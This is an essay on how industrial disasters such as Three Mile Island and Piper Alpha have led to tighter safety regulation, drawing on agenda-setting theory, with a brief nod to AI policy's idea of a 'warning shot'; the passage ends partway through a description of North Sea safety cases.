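# Disasters as triggers for tighter safety regulation, and what they imply for AI

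## How an accident can change safety rules: attention, timing and ratchets

When an industrial accident kills people or ruins a coastline, governments often rewrite that industry's safety rules. The oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and the United States passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. The attacks of September 11, 2001 led to changes in aviation security around the world. Political scientists study this pattern as part of agenda-setting, the process by which a few of a society's many problems get policymakers' attention. People in AI policy now discuss it too, and some expect strict rules only after a "warning shot", a limited incident that reveals a larger danger early enough to act on it.

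An accident does not necessarily cause the rules that follow it. Governments in rich countries added safety and environmental rules through much of the twentieth century, and some of those that followed a disaster would probably have arrived a little later without one. When the Exxon Valdez hit a reef, Congress had been deadlocked over oil-spill legislation for fourteen years, according to the political scientist Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997). The spill may have broken a deadlock that would have lasted another decade, or, after so much preparation, a law may have been coming anyway and the spill only determined its timing or made it stricter. Distinguishing between these explanations requires some theory of how accidents affect political systems and some care in choosing which accidents to study.

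### What counts as a focusing event

The term "focusing event" comes from John Kingdon, whose 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* supplied much of the field's vocabulary. Kingdon used it loosely, for a disaster, a powerful symbol or even a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland wanted a definition that would let researchers count such events. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-authored, reproduces the resulting definition and calls the study behind it the gold standard in research on disaster policy. Under this definition, a focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, and the harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or "community of interest", such as the crews of one kind of oil platform. Policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time.

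Suddenness separates an explosion from a slow rise in lung disease, which officials learn about through statistics, or what Kingdon calls "indicators". Rarity is why a plane crash leads the news and a car crash does not, although cars kill far more people. Because the definition includes possible future harm, it also covers near misses, events that could have become disasters but did little or no damage. Concentration matters because victims who share a town or a trade can find one another and organise. Perhaps the least obvious criterion is that officials and the public learn of the event at the same time, which leaves officials no chance to prepare a position or play the danger down before everyone else hears of it.

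DeLeo and colleagues checked COVID-19 against this list. The pandemic was rare and plainly harmful. It was not sudden for American policymakers, who had about three weeks between China's report of a cluster of infections and the first case in the United States. It was also global, and health officials knew of it before the public did. Although it failed most of the criteria, it still took over the agenda, and Congress passed eleven related laws between March and August 2020. The definition describes only one of the routes to political attention, the one that industrial accidents usually take.

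Birkland's full phrase is "potential focusing event". The word "potential" matters because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will draw. If researchers used the term only for events that had already changed the agenda, the claim that focusing events change agendas would be true by definition. Including potential events lets them list every event that meets the criteria and count how many changed the agenda.

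The share may be changing. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, whose abstract appeared in May 2026, used Google search data to compare public interest in eighteen hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the pandemic. It found significantly less interest in the hurricanes during and after the pandemic than in those before it. Six storms per group is a small sample, and search data is a weak measure of concern, but the result is a reason not to assume that a disaster today would get as much attention as a similar one did in 1989.

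### How an event opens a policy window

Attention alone does not change safety rules. Kingdon explained what else has to happen by dividing policymaking into three streams, an approach now known as the multiple streams framework. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, sets out the streams in their current form. The problem stream holds the issues that compete for policymakers' attention. The policy stream holds ideas and worked-out proposals, which specialists inside and outside government may refine for years without a particular crisis in mind. The politics stream consists of who holds office, what interest groups want, and the "national mood", meaning public opinion as elected officials read it. Most of the time the three run separately, so engineers may be refining a standard that no minister has asked for while ministers worry about a problem for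 which nobody has a solution.

A policy window is a short period when change is possible because attention to a problem, an available solution and political will coincide. Someone still has to connect them, and Kingdon called the person or group that does so a policy entrepreneur. Policy entrepreneurs promote a prepared solution and attach it to a problem when a window opens. Hemesath (2025), in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, uses the term "consequential coupling" for cases in which the entrepreneur attaches a finished proposal to something policymakers already see as a problem. A change of government can also open a window, but the entrepreneur then starts from the political opportunity rather than from a problem.

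An accident generally draws more attention to one problem than to its competitors, but it does not settle what the problem is. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) treat persuasion about how to understand an issue that is open to several interpretations as a large part of agenda-setting. An explosion on a platform can be blamed on a careless operator, a bad valve or a missed inspection, and each explanation points to a different remedy. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that interest groups often work to widen the issue after an event, or to contain it.

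A solution must also already exist. *The COVID-19 exams fiasco across the UK*, a study of how British governments handled cancelled school examinations, lists a technically and politically feasible solution among the conditions for major change, and describes ministers who twice acted quickly without fixing the problem. Finally, someone in power must take up the proposal. *Travelling Far and Wide?*, which applies the framework to autocracies, specifies an office-holder, such as the relevant minister, who is willing to try to assemble a majority. Most of these conditions can be identified in the Exxon Valdez case. Oiled beaches were the problem, fourteen years of stalled legislation supplied the proposals, and public outrage presumably made it politically riskier for opponents in Congress to keep blocking them.

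The multiple streams framework is more useful as a checklist of what to look for around an accident than as proof that the accident caused the rule. Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, in *Methods and Best Practices in Multiple Streams Applications*, state its core hypothesis: agenda change becomes more likely if a window opens, the streams are ready and an entrepreneur pushes. This is hard to test on a single accident, because if nothing changed, one can always say that some stream was not ready. The framework's popularity is not much evidence for it either. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted 3,459 articles that cited it between 2014 and 2022, but only 334 that declared in their abstracts that they were applying it.

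According to a related theory, punctuated equilibrium, policy barely changes for long periods and then changes a great deal in short bursts, because policymakers can attend to only a few issues at once and leave the rest alone. In this theory, disasters, court rulings and political upheavals can all trigger a burst.

### Why the window closes

The best-known description of how public interest fades is the five-stage "issue-attention cycle" that Anthony Downs proposed in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). In the first stage, a bad condition exists and alarms some experts but not the public. In the second, a dramatic series of events brings "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", in which people are frightened but also confident that somebody can solve the problem soon. In the third, they learn what a solution would cost and that the problem comes from arrangements that benefit many of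 them. In the fourth, interest declines as some people grow discouraged, others feel threatened and others get bored, while a newer issue enters its own second stage. In the fifth, the issue gets less attention for a long time, with occasional revivals of interest.

Downs thought an issue was likely to go through this cycle if it hurt only a minority, if a majority or a powerful minority benefited from its causes, and if it was not exciting enough to hold the public's interest. His examples were social problems such as poverty and racism, but the description fits industrial safety fairly well. A refinery fire injures a few hundred people at most, millions buy the petrol, and valve maintenance is too dull for television.

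Kingdon's own reasons why a policy window closes, as summarized by Commons Library, a resource site for campaigners, overlap with this and add some mechanisms. The crisis passes, a key official leaves, no single alternative emerges, or the problem seems to have been fixed. Because a window can close for that last reason, a quick, partial measure can shut out a better one that was six months from ready. A technical inquiry into a complex accident commonly takes a year or more, so the people best placed to use the window are those who wrote their proposal before they knew the cause. Some of the measures adopted will therefore fit the accident badly.

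Further evidence of a problem can also keep a policy window open. *Towards understanding the drivers of policy change*, a case study of tuberculosis control in South Africa, repeats Kingdon's point that focusing events have only passing effects unless firmer signs of a problem accompany them. After an industrial accident, such a sign might be an inspection that finds the same defect at other plants.

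### Ratchets and pendulums

A new rule may or may not outlast the attention that caused it. A tightening that does is called a ratchet. The idea comes from the economic historian Robert Higgs's 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*, which concerns the growth of American government in general. In the passage that Reason's *Big Government* quotes, Higgs says that government shrank after each major crisis but remained larger than it would have been if it had kept growing at its pre-crisis rate. Because the comparison is with the earlier trend, rules that are stricter ten years after an accident than on the day before it show no ratchet if they were already getting stricter at that pace.

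In an encyclopedia article for Econlib, Higgs explains why the return is incomplete. Statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings preserve emergency powers after the emergency ends. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War. Crises also change people's beliefs. Many Americans who had opposed big government in 1930 changed their minds after fifteen years of depression and war, and one result was the federal government's 1946 pledge to manage the economy.

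The spending figures in the same article support Higgs up to a point. British government spending rose from 12.7% of GDP in 1913 to 26.2% in 1920, and American spending from 7.5% to 12.1%. Sweden, which stayed out of the First World War, went from 10.4% to 10.9%. But Sweden stayed out of the Second World War too, and by 1980 its government was spending 60.1% of GDP, more than Britain, France, Germany, Japan or the United States, so fighting a world war cannot explain that growth. Higgs allows for this, giving industrialisation and ideology large roles alongside crises. Higgs's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* (2013) admits that fellow economists have been especially inclined to reject the hypothesis, but replies that spending is the wrong measure because the scope and power of government are hard to quantify. The same problem applies to safety rules, which cost the state little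 and operators a great deal, so budget data cannot show whether they ratchet.

Peters and Hogwood (1985) came closer to a test in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*. They took 2,071 changes in the organisation of the US federal government between March 1933 and July 1982 (agencies founded, replaced or abolished), sorted them by policy area, and found that nearly every area had a clear peak decade. In defence, international affairs, welfare, education and transportation, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. They concluded that "the cycle is asymmetric", meaning that government activity falls after its peak, but not all the way back. New agencies also tended to be replaced by successors with similar tasks, and by then those tasks had staff and clients ready to defend them.

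I would not lean hard on the 66%.

The last "decade" in the data covers twelve and a half years and the first covers less than seven, which inflates the later count by comparison. Transportation had 59 changes from 1933 to the end of the 1950s and 22 after its peak in the 1960s, a fall from about 2.2 a year to about 1.8. Founding an agency is also different from making a rule stricter. The finding that governments usually replace agencies and seldom return to the earlier state seems more reliable than the size of the effect.

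The alternative to a ratchet is a pendulum, in which rules tighten after a disaster and loosen once their costs are more visible than the danger. There is good reason to expect this, because operators pay for a safety rule every year and nobody can point to the accidents it prevented. Direct evidence is scarce. A 1995 column in the Los Angeles Times describes a repeating cycle of alarm, backlash and silence, but in press coverage of the environment, which can change while the law stays the same. Downs wrote that institutions founded at the height of concern "almost always persist" after the public has moved on, and gave the example of the Office of Economic Opportunity, which was founded for the War on Poverty and survived with far less money than its task required. A single reform can therefore follow both patterns, with the statute staying in force while the budget for inspectors falls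 back.

### What to measure, and which cases to count

Safety regulation can tighten in three ways, which need not occur together. A government can make a requirement stricter, for instance by lowering a permitted pressure. It can enforce an existing requirement more strictly, with more inspections or larger fines. Or it can shift the burden of proof, so that an operator must show that a plant is safe before starting it, whereas previously the regulator had to show that the plant was dangerous in order to stop it. This third change can matter most and can be the hardest to detect by counting new rules.

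It also helps to distinguish four outcomes: attention, a formal rule, compliance with the rule, and a lasting effect on safety. Each can occur without the next. School shootings in the United States draw enormous attention but, as DeLeo and colleagues note, do not often lead to policy change. The COVID-19 laws passed in 2020 paid for relief, testing and care, but none was designed to prevent the next pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues also warn that a new law is no evidence that anyone has learned anything, since many laws only send more money to existing programmes. We need inspection records to establish compliance and years of accident data to establish a lasting effect, and even then a rare disaster may be absent from the data by luck.

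Verdicts on a single accident can differ simply because people count different results. Birkland judged that the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island had less concrete results than the Exxon Valdez spill, because nuclear politics was already polarised. That judgement concerns results in the political arena, and someone who counted the regulator's own orders to plant owners might reach a different conclusion.

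The main problem with the evidence is how cases are selected. Writers on this subject often return to Three Mile Island, the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, partly because rules changed afterwards. Suppose an industry has a hundred serious accidents, and strict new rules follow ten of them within two years. A book about those ten would show new rules after every accident, although the true rate is one in ten. If strict new rules also arrive in one in ten two-year periods without an accident, then accidents made no difference to how often rules tightened, even though the ten cases would be just as convincing.

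A close study of one famous case can still show how a change came about, including whether a draft existed before the accident, who promoted it when the accident made change possible, and whether it became stricter before it was adopted. To judge how often accidents lead to tighter rules, we also need to look at disasters after which little changed, strict rules that governments adopted without a disaster at home, and studies that compare many events.

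## Three Mile Island, 1979: the rewriting of American reactor safety rules

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of the second reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, stopped. The reactor shut down within seconds, as designed, and a relief valve opened to let off pressure. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close, so the operators believed the valve was shut. Other instruments suggested that the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

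The accident killed nobody, and almost all of its political force came from harm that might have happened. *The Most Studied Nuclear Accident in History*, a review by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that several studies of the radiation doses had found a negligible effect on the physical health of residents and plant workers. The review also described the accident as demoralising for people. Two days into the accident, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and well over 100,000 people left the area.

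### From the inquiry to the orders

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, acted before any inquiry into the accident was finished. It had plants with the same make of reactor shut down for changes, and it issued no new operating licences until February 1980.

President Jimmy Carter appointed a twelve-member commission chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The Kemeny Commission reported at the end of October 1979 that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people had not failed. It blamed managers, designers and regulators as well as the operators. Training had not prepared the operators for a small leak combined with confusing readings. The NRC had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe and paid much less attention to minor faults that add up. Both the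 agency and the industry had come to believe the plants were already safe enough.

The commission wanted a single administrator, answerable to the president, in place of the NRC's five commissioners. It also wanted a stronger role for the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts that Congress had established to check the agency's technical judgement. It told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. Carter replied on 7 December. He kept the five commissioners but moved much of the authority over staff and emergencies to their chairman. GAO endorsed this reorganisation, which took effect in October 1980.

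The NRC's staff meanwhile gathered the recommendations of the various inquiries into the Action Plan of May 1980, which had 176 items. In one volume, the NRC answered comments from the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's trade association, point by point and noted where it had changed the plan as a result.

Items in the Action Plan were not binding in themselves. In November 1980 Darrell Eisenhut, the NRC's director of licensing, sent plant owners a letter with binding requirements, which covered the items the commissioners had approved so far and included schedules and technical details. The NRC published the letter as *Clarification of TMI Action Plan Requirements* (1980). Owners had to install an instrument that showed the actual position of the relief valve, put an engineer on every shift to advise the operators, review the layout of their control rooms, and build emergency centres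 from which officials could follow an accident and inform the public. In August 1980 the NRC had also issued an emergency-planning rule that required plans for a zone of about ten miles around each plant, a quick means of alerting everyone in that zone, and regular exercises with state and local officials. Most of these rules were prescriptive, meaning they specified which equipment or procedures owners had to use.

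Congress passed no reactor-safety law on the scale of the Oil Pollution Act, which helps explain why Birkland rated the accident's results below those of the Exxon Valdez spill. The regulator already had the legal power to change licence terms, so it could tighten the rules without waiting for Congress.

### The industry's own inspectors

The utilities moved faster than the government. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), with a retired admiral as its first president. INPO sends teams of its own staff and engineers borrowed from other utilities to each plant. The teams watch people work, compare what they see with the industry's best practice, and rate the plant. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but reports them to the chief executives of the other companies, who can see which of their peers are performing poorly.

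Through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), utilities gave their competitors a degree of access that companies seldom allow. The political scientist Joseph Rees explained why in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). After 1979, every utility knew that an accident at the worst-run plant could shut down all the others. But peer pressure had limits. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. The company changed its leadership only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) closed the plant in 1987, after learning that operators slept on duty. INPO's influence therefore depended partly on the NRC's power to close plants, so some of the credit INPO receives for the industry's later record belongs to the NRC.

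### What was still unfinished in 1985

Operator training improved first, and quickly. GAO's *Problems and Delays Overshadow NRC's Initial Success in Improving Reactor Operators' Capabilities* (1982) found that within two years the NRC had required several measures to improve the training and qualifications of control-room staff, and utilities had carried them out. GAO believed these measures had made plants safer in the short term, but they were interim solutions, and the permanent ones were delayed. In 1985 the NRC decided to rely on INPO's accreditation of training programmes instead of issuing its own binding rule. A federal appeals court held in 1990 that a 1982 statute required the NRC to issue binding instructions, and the NRC issued the training rule in 1993, fourteen years after the accident.

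GAO's *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission Should Report on Progress in Implementing Lessons Learned* (1985) examined the work of both the NRC and the utilities on the whole Action Plan. It recommended that the NRC's chairman give Congress a one-time account of each of the 176 items. The NRC delivered this account in January 1987, eighteen months after the recommendation and almost eight years after the accident.

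Auditors were still asking for such a list in 1985, which suggests that few people outside the agency were following the programme closely by then. A growing workload can also leave work undone. GAO's *Management Weaknesses Affect Nuclear Regulatory Commission Efforts To Address Safety Issues* (1984) found that the NRC was resolving safety issues common to many plants faster than before, but its backlog had grown because the accident and other sources had brought so many new issues to light.

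The NRC's record on inspection is harder to excuse. GAO surveyed NRC inspectors and utility officials for *Better Inspection Management Would Improve Oversight of Operating Nuclear Plants*, and many thought the inspection programme had improved since the accident. But part of the NRC's enforcement was loosening by 1983, four years after the accident. The average inspection time per plant fell that year, even though the NRC was still tightening its requirements and the list of things to inspect was getting longer.

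In October 1985 the NRC made it harder for its staff to impose "backfits", the changes it requires at plants that already have a construction permit. Under the revised rule, staff had to show by documented analysis that a change would substantially increase protection. GAO's *Process for Backfitting Changes in Nuclear Plants Has Improved* (1985) had found staff pressing for changes without such analysis, and the industry estimated the cost of backfits at up to $90 million for each of the 35 oldest plants.

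### Whether the reactors became safer

Carrying out a requirement does not by itself reduce risk. But *Learning by Accident?* (1996), by the economists Paul David, Roland Maude-Griffin and Geoffrey Rothwell, found that the risk of unplanned shutdowns at American nuclear plants fell after Three Mile Island.

Unplanned outages are reasonable to measure because many serious accidents would start as one. Three Mile Island began with a routine pump failure. But the yearly chance of core damage is roughly the number of such disturbances per year multiplied by the chance that the safety systems and operators fail to cope with one, and counting outages measures only the first factor. Suppose a reactor has eight disturbances a year, each with a one in 100,000 chance of ending in core damage. Cutting the disturbances to four halves the risk, provided that the chance of each one ending in core damage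 stays the same. If the backup equipment deteriorates enough to double that chance, the risk returns to its original level even though the outage record has improved.

According to GAO, the NRC found that one of its revised requirements, for testing the diesel generators that supply a plant with standby power, had made the generators less reliable. The same audit describes two utilities that each spent about $100,000 on instruments to measure a chemical used to control the reaction, because NRC staff were worried about accidents involving it. The agency later decided that these accidents posed no significant risk to the public.

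The outage study also cannot easily separate the effect of the rules from the effects of other changes after March 1979. Every American plant came under the new rules at about the same time, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. INPO began its visits in the same period, and operators gained experience every year. Owners had seen another company lose a nearly new reactor in a morning. They also had a commercial reason to avoid outages, since an idle reactor earns no revenue.

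No American power reactor has suffered a comparable core melt since Three Mile Island. This is some evidence that reactors became safer, but luck could also explain it. GAO put the industry's total operating experience in 1985 at 870 reactor-years, and American plants have added roughly 4,000 since then. If the risk per reactor-year had never changed, a single accident would have had about an 18% chance of falling in the first 870 of those 4,870 reactor-years.

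### What was already under way before 1979

American reactor rules had been tightening for a decade before the accident. The quality-assurance criteria and the first rule on backfits both date from 1970. In 1973 the government set stricter standards for emergency cooling after long public hearings. The next year Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave its regulatory role to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama led to new guidance on fire protection.

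Costs rose too. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff calculated in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) that, after inflation, a kilowatt of nuclear capacity completed in 1978 cost more than twice as much as one completed in 1971. Utilities ordered about forty reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, by which time they had cancelled dozens. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had forecast, and borrowing had become expensive. The American nuclear boom ended before Three Mile Island, contrary to the familiar story, though the accident made the plants still under construction slower and costlier to finish.

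The accident's own contribution is hard to see against that earlier trend, which is the comparison Higgs's ratchet requires. Cost figures do not isolate that contribution, because they combine the cost of new rules with the costs of labour, interest and poor management.

The content of the rules is better evidence that the accident prompted them. An order to show the true position of a relief valve could hardly have come from anything else. The same is true of the agency's sudden concern with operators, after years of focusing mostly on equipment such as pipes and pumps.

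In September 1977, eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The operators there also cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at low power, somebody recognised the problem after about twenty minutes, and there was no damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned colleagues in writing that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core. The company had not passed this warning on to the operators at Three Mile Island by the time their own valve stuck. The people responsible for learning from such events could have learned the technical lesson in 1977, but the public did not hear about the near miss and almost nothing changed as a result of it.

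Some of the remedies were also older than the accident. In 1978 the NRC had begun to station inspectors permanently at plants. That December, a joint NRC and Environmental Protection Agency task force proposed planning for emergencies within about ten miles of a reactor, and the August 1980 rule used that distance. GAO noted that its earlier reports had identified many of the problems the accident investigations found. This looks much like one of Kingdon's policy windows. The accident probably brought the emergency-planning rule forward by some years. It seems to have created almost all of the concern with operators, even though the warnings were already on file. Its effect on the overall burden of regulation is much less certain.

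### The overhaul of 2025 and 2026

The NRC later dropped some of its 1980 requirements. In November 1980, for example, it had told plants to have special systems for sampling reactor coolant after an accident, but in 2000 it began to let plants give them up. Such changes came one at a time and attracted little notice. A much broader change began on 23 May 2025, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. Trump wants to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050, as demand for electricity surges, partly because of data centres.

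The largest piece, a 553-page proposal, came on 1 July 2026. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes it as covering nearly every stage of a plant's life, from siting to decommissioning. Applicants could propose their own risk-based criteria where the rules now fix a number, such as a maximum temperature or dose. Owners could make more changes to a plant without asking the NRC first. Renewed licences could run for 40 years instead of the current maximum of 20. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports the agency's estimate that the proposal would save it and the industry up to $1.86 billion. A second proposal, issued the same day, would drop the principle that radiation exposure must be "as low as reasonably achievable" but keep the current legal dose limits.

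A further proposal followed in September. It would make the licensing of control-room staff more flexible, cut routine reporting, and change how the NRC imposes new requirements on existing plants (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

These proposals are not yet law. In July, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that advocates for advanced reactors, compiled a schedule that listed 29 December 2026 as the planned date for the final version of the main licensing rule. NRC chairman Ho Nieh has said the commission might take it up around the end of the year or early in 2027.

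Some smaller changes are already final. A rule finalised in October lets companies use test data from reactors that the Energy Department or the military has already tried out. Applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences between the test reactor and their own. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), which carries the agency's announcement, calls the rule the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the order. On 30 October the agency also finalised a rule on contested licensing hearings. Newsroom America reported that it aims to settle most cases in about a year and the simplest in six months.

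In November the NRC narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which the Kemeny Commission had wanted to strengthen. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the committee will concentrate on novel designs and significant safety issues, and its chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the change. Gayed's investor newsletter, *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (2026), counts 85 licence renewals that would no longer need the committee's review. The NRC issued the change as a direct final rule, which agencies use when they expect no serious objection and can withdraw if they receive one. The public can comment until 17 December.

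Sorting the affected rules by age shows how much of the overhaul concerns Three Mile Island.

| Rule or institution | Origin | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-mile emergency planning zone | 1980, after the accident | July proposal would let the zone vary with a reactor's risk |
| Details of public alerts and of exercises before start-up | 1980, after the accident | July proposal would relax them |
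| Assurance that protective measures can and will work in an emergency | 1980, after the accident | Stays |
| Prompt reports of plant events to the NRC | 1980, after the accident | September proposal would revise them for non-emergencies |
| INPO's plant evaluations | 1979, after the accident | Stay, since INPO is a private body |
| Quality-assurance criteria | 1970 | Stay, with a lighter alternative |
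| Radiation "as low as reasonably achievable" | About 50 years old | Separate July proposal would remove it |
| Reviews by the advisory committee | 1957 | November rule narrows them |

Emergency planning stands to lose the most of any part of the post-accident programme. The equipment that the NRC ordered in 1980 is mostly safe from the overhaul for now, because it is already in the plants and the new risk-based criteria would be voluntary. Several of the overhaul's best-known targets are rules that predate the accident, so it is a general loosening that includes some of the 1980 rules among many others. It could begin without anyone arguing that the lessons of Three Mile Island were wrong. If the proposals become final, the tighter standards adopted after the accident may largely survive at the plants that were running in 1979 but weaken for reactors not yet built.

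The NRC (2026) argues that its regulations "have not kept pace with new technologies and our energy needs". Much of the rulebook assumes a large reactor cooled by ordinary water. The developer of a reactor a hundredth of that size must either meet requirements that make no sense for it or apply for repeated exemptions, which Nieh, the NRC's chairman, calls inefficient and unpredictable. A ten-mile emergency planning zone may be pointless around a reactor that could not release enough radiation to threaten anyone a mile away. Emergency measures can also do harm. The evacuation around the Fukushima plant in Japan in 2011 killed far more people than the radiation did. On radiation, Nieh told reporters that the NRC was "just removing the ambiguity", and McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power* that Nieh expects no major change at existing large plants.

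The case against starts from what went wrong in 1979. The July proposal would focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". Before Three Mile Island, the NRC's experts also judged which accidents were credible, and they gave little prominence to one in which a valve stuck and operators misunderstood the problem for two hours. Emergency plans exist in case the safety analysis is wrong, so using the same analysis to shrink them is somewhat circular. Dose limits would stay, but exposures, which operators now keep well below those limits, could rise towards them.

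Supporters of risk-based rules can fairly reply that the government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large attempt to calculate the probabilities of reactor accidents, ranked small leaks and human error as greater dangers than the rupture of a big pipe. It identified the right priorities four years before Three Mile Island, when the prescriptive rules did not. But the NRC did little with the finding, and risk calculations protect people only if regulators act on unwelcome results.

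The agency's freedom to do so is now in some doubt. Trump removed the NRC's chairman from that post on Inauguration Day in 2025, and in mid-2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a president may in certain circumstances dismiss members of independent commissions, as the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement* reports. Presidential control isn't necessarily bad for safety. The Kemeny Commission itself recommended an administrator whom the president could dismiss, but it did so seven months after an accident, to a president who wanted tighter rules. The present order sets deadlines for the NRC's licensing decisions, and Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* lists eight proposals with comment periods in July and August 2026 alone. Outside engineers had 45 days to check the longest proposal for mistakes.

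## Piper Alpha, 1988: the change to safety cases in the North Sea

A fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 men on 6 July 1988. Britain then required each operator to argue in writing that its own platform was safe, and made it illegal to run a platform until the regulator had accepted the argument. After Three Mile Island, by contrast, the American regulator had mostly told plant owners what to install. The British regime is still in force, so there are three decades of records on how it has worked.

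### The rules before the fire

Britain's offshore safety law had also grown out of an accident, the collapse of the drilling rig Sea Gem in 1965. The inquiry led to the Mineral Workings (Offshore Installations) Act 1971. According to *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992), the Act put one manager in charge of each installation, with powers like those of a ship's master. Later regulations on construction, emergency procedures and working practices were largely prescriptive, so an inspector could check a platform against them item by item.

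The Department of Energy both enforced these rules and promoted oil and gas production. In September 1978 the Labour government asked a committee under J. H. Burgoyne, an expert on fires and explosions, to examine the Department's safety regulations. According to Hansard (1980), the official record of Parliament, the committee was also asked to judge how effective the regulations were. Its 1980 report left the Department in charge, although the committee's trade unionists dissented. By February 1981 the Department's petroleum engineering division enforced the rules, with four inspectors on loan from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulated workplace safety on land (Hansard, *Offshore Safety*, 1981).

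Politicians later disagreed about whether the government had followed Burgoyne's advice. Five months after the fire, the energy minister Peter Morrison said that the existing regime closely reflected the committee's recommendations (Hansard, 1988). Labour's Frank Dobson argued that the government had done virtually nothing about the report (Hansard, 1990). Each was partly right, because the Department had kept its role, as the committee's majority wanted, but had also kept its prescriptive rules, although the report had called for a goal-setting approach.

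Dobson also said that eight full-time field inspectors had covered 217 installations at the time of the fire. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, replied that there were 60 inspectors in 1990, twice as many as in 1980.

### What the fire exposed

On the evening of the fire, a pump handling condensate, a light liquid that comes up with natural gas, stopped working. The night crew started a similar pump. They did not know that the outgoing shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance, because the platform's permit-to-work system, the paperwork used to tell workers which equipment is out of service, had failed. Condensate escaped where the valve had been and exploded. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* gives this breakdown in communication as the trigger for the blast.

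The explosion started oil fires, and their heat burst the pipelines connecting Piper Alpha to other platforms, releasing far more gas. The automatic fire pumps were on manual control. Many of the men gathered in the accommodation block and waited for an evacuation that nobody could organise. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that fewer of them might have died if someone had told them to get out by any means they could.

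Checking equipment against a rulebook would have missed much of what went wrong on Piper Alpha. Occidental, the operator, had a permit-to-work system, and a court had already fined the company over a fatal accident in which that system broke down. The Department of Energy had inspected the platform regularly and found deficiencies, but Cullen criticised its inspectors for paying too little attention to how Occidental managed safety.

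### The inquiry and the new regulator

The government set up the inquiry a week after the fire. Cullen heard 260 witnesses over 13 months, and his report, published on 12 November 1990, contained 106 recommendations. The government accepted all of them the same day.

One reason the policy window stayed open for as long as twenty-eight months is that the government had committed itself to acting on the inquiry's findings. Before Cullen had finished, Oil & Gas Journal's *UKOOA Proposes Single Regulatory Entity* reported that ministers would implement whatever safety recommendations the inquiry made. Ministers also took the more obvious steps without waiting for the inquiry. In 1989 they required emergency shutdown valves on pipelines, so that one platform's gas could not feed another's fire, and gave offshore workers the right to elect safety representatives.

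Cullen wanted a single regulator within HSE. Responsibility for offshore safety moved to HSE in April 1991, and the Offshore Safety Act 1992 completed the transfer. Barrell, who ran HSE's new Offshore Safety Division, reported that its staff grew from about 100 to 226 in the first year, with a target of 400. The government planned to raise the annual budget from £13 million to £35 million within four years. A second Act protected safety representatives from dismissal for doing their job.

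Accounts differ on why the Department lost its role. Scott and Bunn (2018), in *Piper Alpha*, attribute the change to a conflict of interest, since the Department was also responsible for developing oil and gas. But Wakeham told the Commons in 1990 that Cullen had not based the recommendation on independence, and had found no evidence that the Department put production before safety. Wakeham had a reason to defend his department, but the report was public that day, so MPs could check his claim. Piper Alpha is therefore weaker evidence than people often assume for separating the promotion of an industry from its regulation, and better evidence that a regulator needs enough trained inspectors, who need to examine management as well as hardware.

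### What an operator had to show

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 took effect on 31 May 1993 and required one for every installation in British waters. Preparing a safety case involved roughly these steps:

1. The operator identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, such as a gas leak or a blowout.
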